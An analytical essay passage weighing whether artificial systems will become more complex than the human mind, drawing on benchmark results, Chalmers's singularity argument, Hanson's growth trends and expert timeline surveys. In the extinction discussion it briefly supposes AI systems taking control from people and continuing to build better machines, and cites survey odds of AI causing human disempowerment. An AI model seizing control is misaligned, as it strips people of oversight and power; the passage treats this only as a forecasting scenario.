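Landgrebe and Smith do not accept that high test scores show general intelligence. They cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on this test. Its staff had checked 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also recall some of the official solutions, presumably from their training data. Leading models had scored over 70% on this test, but only about 23% on a later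 one that used private code. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the later test was also harder, and that flawed tests don't prove their thesis.

They also predict that tests whose material is constantly renewed and kept out of training will show that machines can't cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training data. Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of this, because nobody could have put the answers in the training data. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace conjecture was new, and so were the results that OpenAI's model found on hundreds of other problems. If the prediction means that models can only repeat or slightly vary what they have seen, it is wrong.

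Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, whereas people live in a world that keeps changing. Freelance work is closer to that world. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, have risen quickly, although the best model still fails on most of them. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, the models tended to keep their first ideas, a weakness that Landgrebe and Smith would expect. These results give some support to the claim that AI is less reliable in unfamiliar and changing situations. But the rapid improvement is hard to reconcile with a fixed mathematical barrier, unless the barrier is well above the level that models have reached so far.

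### Copying, matching and exceeding

Much of this dispute depends on whether people mean copying a human mind, matching its abilities, or building something more complex.

Copying a particular person's mind is the most demanding task. Someone who hoped to live on as a computer program would want it to have their own memories and habits, so a program that approximated people in general would not be enough. Chaos and the difficulty of measuring a living brain are serious obstacles.

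Engineers trying to match a mind's abilities don't have to use the mind's methods. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Landgrebe and Smith's argument applies to this goal only if human-level intelligence requires a model of the human mind, and that premise is the argument's weakest step.

An artificial system may not have to copy the human mind or match its abilities to be more complex. A data centre already has more transistors than a brain has synapses, and enough hard drives full of random data would need a longer description than a brain. Both comparisons would hold even if someone proved that computers can't think.

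Landgrebe and Smith would object that a computer is not complex. They call it a "logic system", meaning that its behaviour follows from explicit equations, and they think such systems lack complexity however many parts they have. Jonathan Simon doubts this, pointing out that an AI model's parameters change during training, and that training can get stuck in different places depending on its path and can be chaotic or nearly so. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a logic system can imitate some of a complex system's output without becoming complex itself. Yet they also say that a nuclear reactor is a logic system that becomes complex when it goes out of control. By their own account, then, people can build something that turns into a complex system even if they have no model of what it will do.

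The aims are harder to separate if complexity means complexity of behaviour. Von Neumann's "potentiality to do things" and Ashby's variety of responses are both close to this meaning. To exceed a person on such a measure, a machine would have to respond appropriately in more kinds of situation, which would require many human abilities or others equally varied. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would then count against the forecast if its premises are true.

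## Expert predictions and events that could stop growth

Few AI researchers share Landgrebe and Smith's view that human-level AI is impossible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers. In the poll, 3.9% said that nobody could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. 22.3% said AGI already existed.

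The best-known philosophical argument that machines will go far beyond that level comes from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the most intelligent person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be human-level AI within centuries, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any person within decades, absent defeaters.
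3. If there is AI more intelligent than any person, there will be superintelligence within decades, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be superintelligence within centuries, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to build such systems could be a defeater. Chalmers does not count every possible obstacle as one, because his conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

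### Chalmers's grounds for each premise

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, everyone who wonders about it lives in a place where it did, so our existence is weak evidence of how easily it evolved. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers gives the argument from evolution a secondary role. Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex to simulate within centuries. Chalmers allows the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for any remaining structure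 that matters, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. That would put human-level AI at about 2300 at the latest, though he calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". The AI models of 2026 came from machine learning, which he listed as another possible route.

His case for the next step depends on whether the method that produces human-level AI is extendible (easy to improve). Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation is not extendible either, because a more accurate simulation is only a more faithful copy. A learning algorithm is extendible, because engineers can improve it or train it for longer. The premise that the method will be extendible looks strong in 2026, since companies have kept improving their models by extending the same basic methods.

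The step to superintelligence is the least certain. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation designed a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th would be over 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, no generation would be more than about 21% ahead of those people. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and they are also Thorstad's main objection.

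### From intelligence to complexity

Chalmers's conclusion is about intelligence, so it applies to Kelly's forecast only if a machine far more intelligent than any person would also be many times more complex than a human mind.

Chalmers provides a way to test such premises. One quantity "loosely tracks" another if, for any level of the second, every system with enough of the first exceeds that level. If intelligence loosely tracks complexity, then for any level of complexity, a sufficiently intelligent machine must exceed it. Whether this holds depends on how complexity is measured.

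| Measure | Must a far more intelligent machine score far higher? |
|---|---|
| Variety of useful behaviour | Yes, if intelligence means coping with many kinds of situation |
| Parts and computing power | Probably, but better methods reduce the need for them |
| Description length | Only if it has to store many unrelated facts |
| Energy rate density | No, since efficient machines score lower |
| Integrated information | No, since conventional computers score close to zero |

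The premise has some support from biology, since a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. But brains evolved from similar parts by similar methods, whereas engineers can change the parts and the methods they use.

Chalmers also says it would be enough for his purposes if a property increased with the ability to create systems that have it, even if it did not increase with intelligence itself. A superintelligence could very probably build a more complex machine than people could, on almost any measure. But it would need a reason to do so, and a good designer usually chooses the simplest machine that does the job. The premise is therefore safe for complexity of behaviour but doubtful as a general rule.

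### Prinz's and Hanson's replies

A journal published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article. By his count, about four fully endorsed the claim that an intelligence explosion is likely, another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013), one of the mild sceptics, grants that superintelligence may be likely but stresses that it is not inevitable, because its probability depends on how likely defeaters are. He also uses Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. If superintelligence is likely, it has probably arisen already and created many simulated worlds, so ours is probably one of them. Its creators might then destroy us before we could build anything that threatened them. Chalmers replies that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics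 afterwards, so most simulated worlds would pose little danger to them. Neither philosopher can test his assumptions about such beings.

Prinz's more ordinary point, that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might stop us first, matters more here. Chalmers accepts a conclusion that holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning things that would prevent the outcome. Kelly's forecast has no such condition, so it can't be more likely than the chance that no defeater arrives in time to prevent it.

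The economist Robin Hanson accepted Chalmers's conclusion but thought it followed from history alone. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years when people foraged and about every thousand years when they farmed. Over the last century the world economy has doubled about every 15 years, and another speed-up of similar size would make it double every few months. Civilisation's mental abilities have grown too, and IQ scores in rich countries have risen by about three points per decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect.

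Chalmers objected that these trends are too slow. Three points per decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a person and a mouse. Economic and cultural growth did produce a gap of that size, but over about 100,000 years. Hanson, in *When Is “Soon”?*, describes a future in which the next 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000. He expects such an acceleration mainly because growth has sped up sharply twice before, but two cases are weak evidence that it will happen again.

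Hanson's extrapolation has another weakness as support for Kelly's forecast, because it mainly concerns the abilities of civilisation as a whole. Even at the present pace, the economy would double 20 times in 300 years, growing about a million-fold. But an economy can grow by adding more machines of the same kind, without any single machine becoming more complex.

### Predictions that named centuries

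Some well-known sceptics have also predicted human-level machines within centuries. Shermer (2012) wrote in *In the Year 9595*, a magazine column, that "we are centuries away from AI matching human intelligence". For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked ten technologists and thinkers, including Hanson, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Kurzweil, when computers would be as capable as the brain.

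| Who | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Shermer, 2012 | AI that matches human intelligence | Centuries later, so about 2212 at the earliest |
| Hanson, 2017 | Computers as capable as the brain | By about 2117 if people can emulate brains, otherwise 2217 to 2417 |
| Brooks, 2017 | Machines recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as people | Well after 2117, perhaps by many hundred years |
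| Kurzweil, 2017 | Computers that match, then exceed, people in the areas where people still led | By 2029 |

None of these predictions is due yet. Shermer and Brooks would be proved wrong if such machines arrived soon, but nobody can confirm their dates for generations. Kurzweil has until the end of 2029, though he could be proved right before then.

Shermer argued that nobody understood how a roundworm's few hundred neurons "think", let alone a human brain. That argument is now much weaker, because engineers have built capable AI without understanding the brain. But Shermer also cared about self-awareness. He asked whether IBM's Watson computer, which beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, knew that it had won, and a better test score would not answer that question. He also distrusted prophets who expected the greatest event in history within their own lifetimes.

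Brooks added consciousness to the question of capability, predicting that it would take 50 to 100 years to build a machine as intelligent and conscious as a dog. There is no agreed test of consciousness, so people might dispute his prediction even after its date has passed.

Hanson was writing about capability, and expected computers as capable as brains to replace people in almost all jobs. His range of two to four centuries applies unless someone emulates a human brain, which nobody has done. AI is improving rapidly at freelance work, so a wait of at least two centuries looks too long.

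Kurzweil's prediction looks much less extreme than it did in 2017, but it still requires machines to catch up with humans in physical work and in dealing with people, as well as in programming and mathematics. His better-known forecast for 2045, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), is that people will multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. That would be a joint system of people and machines rather than an artificial system more complex than the mind.

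### What surveys ask and find

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, which questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, summarises the latest results, which appeared in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding years in the earlier surveys were 2061, 2059 and 2047.

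When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer for every task. The two questions describe nearly the same situation, since a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could do every job. The gap was even larger in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and suggests that the occupations question also covers economic deployment. AI Impacts says that it does not know why the gap is so large. The change in wording shifts the answer further than eight years of progress in AI have shifted it.

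Individual answers also vary widely. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a median. Its example, which combines tasks and occupations, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, let people choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". Among respondents from the 100 most cited AI researchers, the median year for a 90% chance of human-level AI was 2070, but the mean was 2168 because a few answers were very late.

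The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. In spring 2026 it asked them about an AI system that could outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047. If the 20% chance that it does not happen this century is included, the experts' forecast reaches a 50% chance in the late 2050s.

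Other groups expect human-level AI much sooner. Volunteers in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. People who volunteer for such a forecast probably expect faster progress than most researchers do.

These surveys record opinions and do not measure progress. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues caution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and staff of the leading AI companies, who now publish less, are probably under-represented. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress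 most, AI experts less so, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But accuracy over one year is weak evidence of accuracy over a century. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted that year's progress about equally well.

None of these surveys asked when a machine will be more complex than a brain. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) came closest to asking about minds themselves, but it covered subjective experience, which a machine could have without being complex. The median AI researcher gave a 25% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100.

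AI Impacts, like Müller and Bostrom, tells respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". The dates its respondents predict therefore depend on the same condition as Chalmers's conclusion, and any estimate of the chance of a disruption has to come from another source.

### Collapse and extinction

Chalmers divides the defeaters that could stop growth into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages, and motivational ones, where people or machines could build the next system but choose not to or stop each other. He thinks the motivational ones are more likely, but most published probabilities are for disasters.

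In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%, and about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. These figures don't simply count against the forecast, because it could still come true if machines took control and kept building better machines. Such a disaster would prevent the forecast from coming true only if it also stopped the machines.

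Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates for catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progresses rapidly by 2030, the median expert gives a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. A catastrophe could meet this threshold and still fall far short of permanently ending technology. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and European technology kept developing afterwards. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) cites an earlier forecasting tournament's estimate of about 3% for human extinction from AI this century.

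A collapse would also have to last a long time to prevent artificial systems from becoming more complex than the human mind by 2426. If a war destroyed every chip factory in 2050 and recovery took a century, engineers would still have 276 years to build such systems.

### Legal limits and loss of demand

Governments could also stop growth by limiting AI or computing power. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count toward the forecast because the company had already released them. Such measures can delay a product without stopping its developer from building larger systems.

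None of these estimates covers a permanent worldwide limit on computing. Such a limit would prove the forecast wrong only if it kept computing at a low level until 2426 in every country able to build large data centres. By comparison, the United States Constitution, one of the oldest still in force, has lasted 237 years. Chalmers doubts that anyone could prevent advanced AI indefinitely. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try, because a foreign power might then build such AI first.

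Researchers' opinion could still shift towards limiting AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. In 2024, AI Impacts found that 34% were most optimistic about faster global development, 34% about slower and 29% about the current pace.

Growth could also end because nobody wants to pay for it. The surveys give no probability for a lasting loss of demand. Investors largely abandoned AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but returned each time. A permanent loss would require every government, company and rich enthusiast to lose interest, because a single large machine would be enough to fulfil the forecast. It is easier to imagine people still wanting useful machines but no longer wanting more complex ones, especially if simpler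 designs work equally well. Chalmers suggests that machines might also choose not to build successors, either because people designed them that way or because successors would not be in their interests.

### Why the date of crossing matters

Suppose that each year there is a 0.2% chance of something that stops growth permanently. The chance of avoiding it for 300 years is

(1 − 0.002)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. An expert estimate of 15% by 2100 works out to slightly more than 0.2% per year, but for catastrophes from which civilisation would probably recover. The tournament's 3% for extinction works out to about 0.04% per year. A rate of 0.2% for a permanent stop is therefore fairly pessimistic, although it has to cover laws and lost demand as well as disasters.

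The forecast requires growth to continue only until a machine passes the threshold, so a later stop would not make it wrong. The table uses the earlier example, in which an AI model's description grows until it is ten times as long as the brain's and each doubling takes longer than the last. The final row shows the latest deadline for the forecast.

| Year the machine passes the threshold | No stop first, at 0.04% per year | At 0.2% per year | At 1% per year |
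|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 (no slowing) | 99% | 97% | 88% |
| 2062 (15% slowing) | 99% | 93% | 70% |
| 2100 (25% slowing) | 97% | 86% | 48% |
| 2242 (40% slowing) | 92% | 65% | 11% |
| 2426 (deadline) | 85% | 45% | 2% |

Machines are already more than ten times ahead on some measures, such as transistors in a data centre compared with synapses in a brain, and no later event can make the forecast false on those measures. Events that could stop growth matter most for measures on which machines are still behind and catching up slowly.

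The constant yearly risk is a simplification, because the danger may be concentrated in the next few decades and may depend on the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if rapidly. Faster growth would leave less time for something to go wrong before machines passed the threshold, but would also make each year more dangerous.
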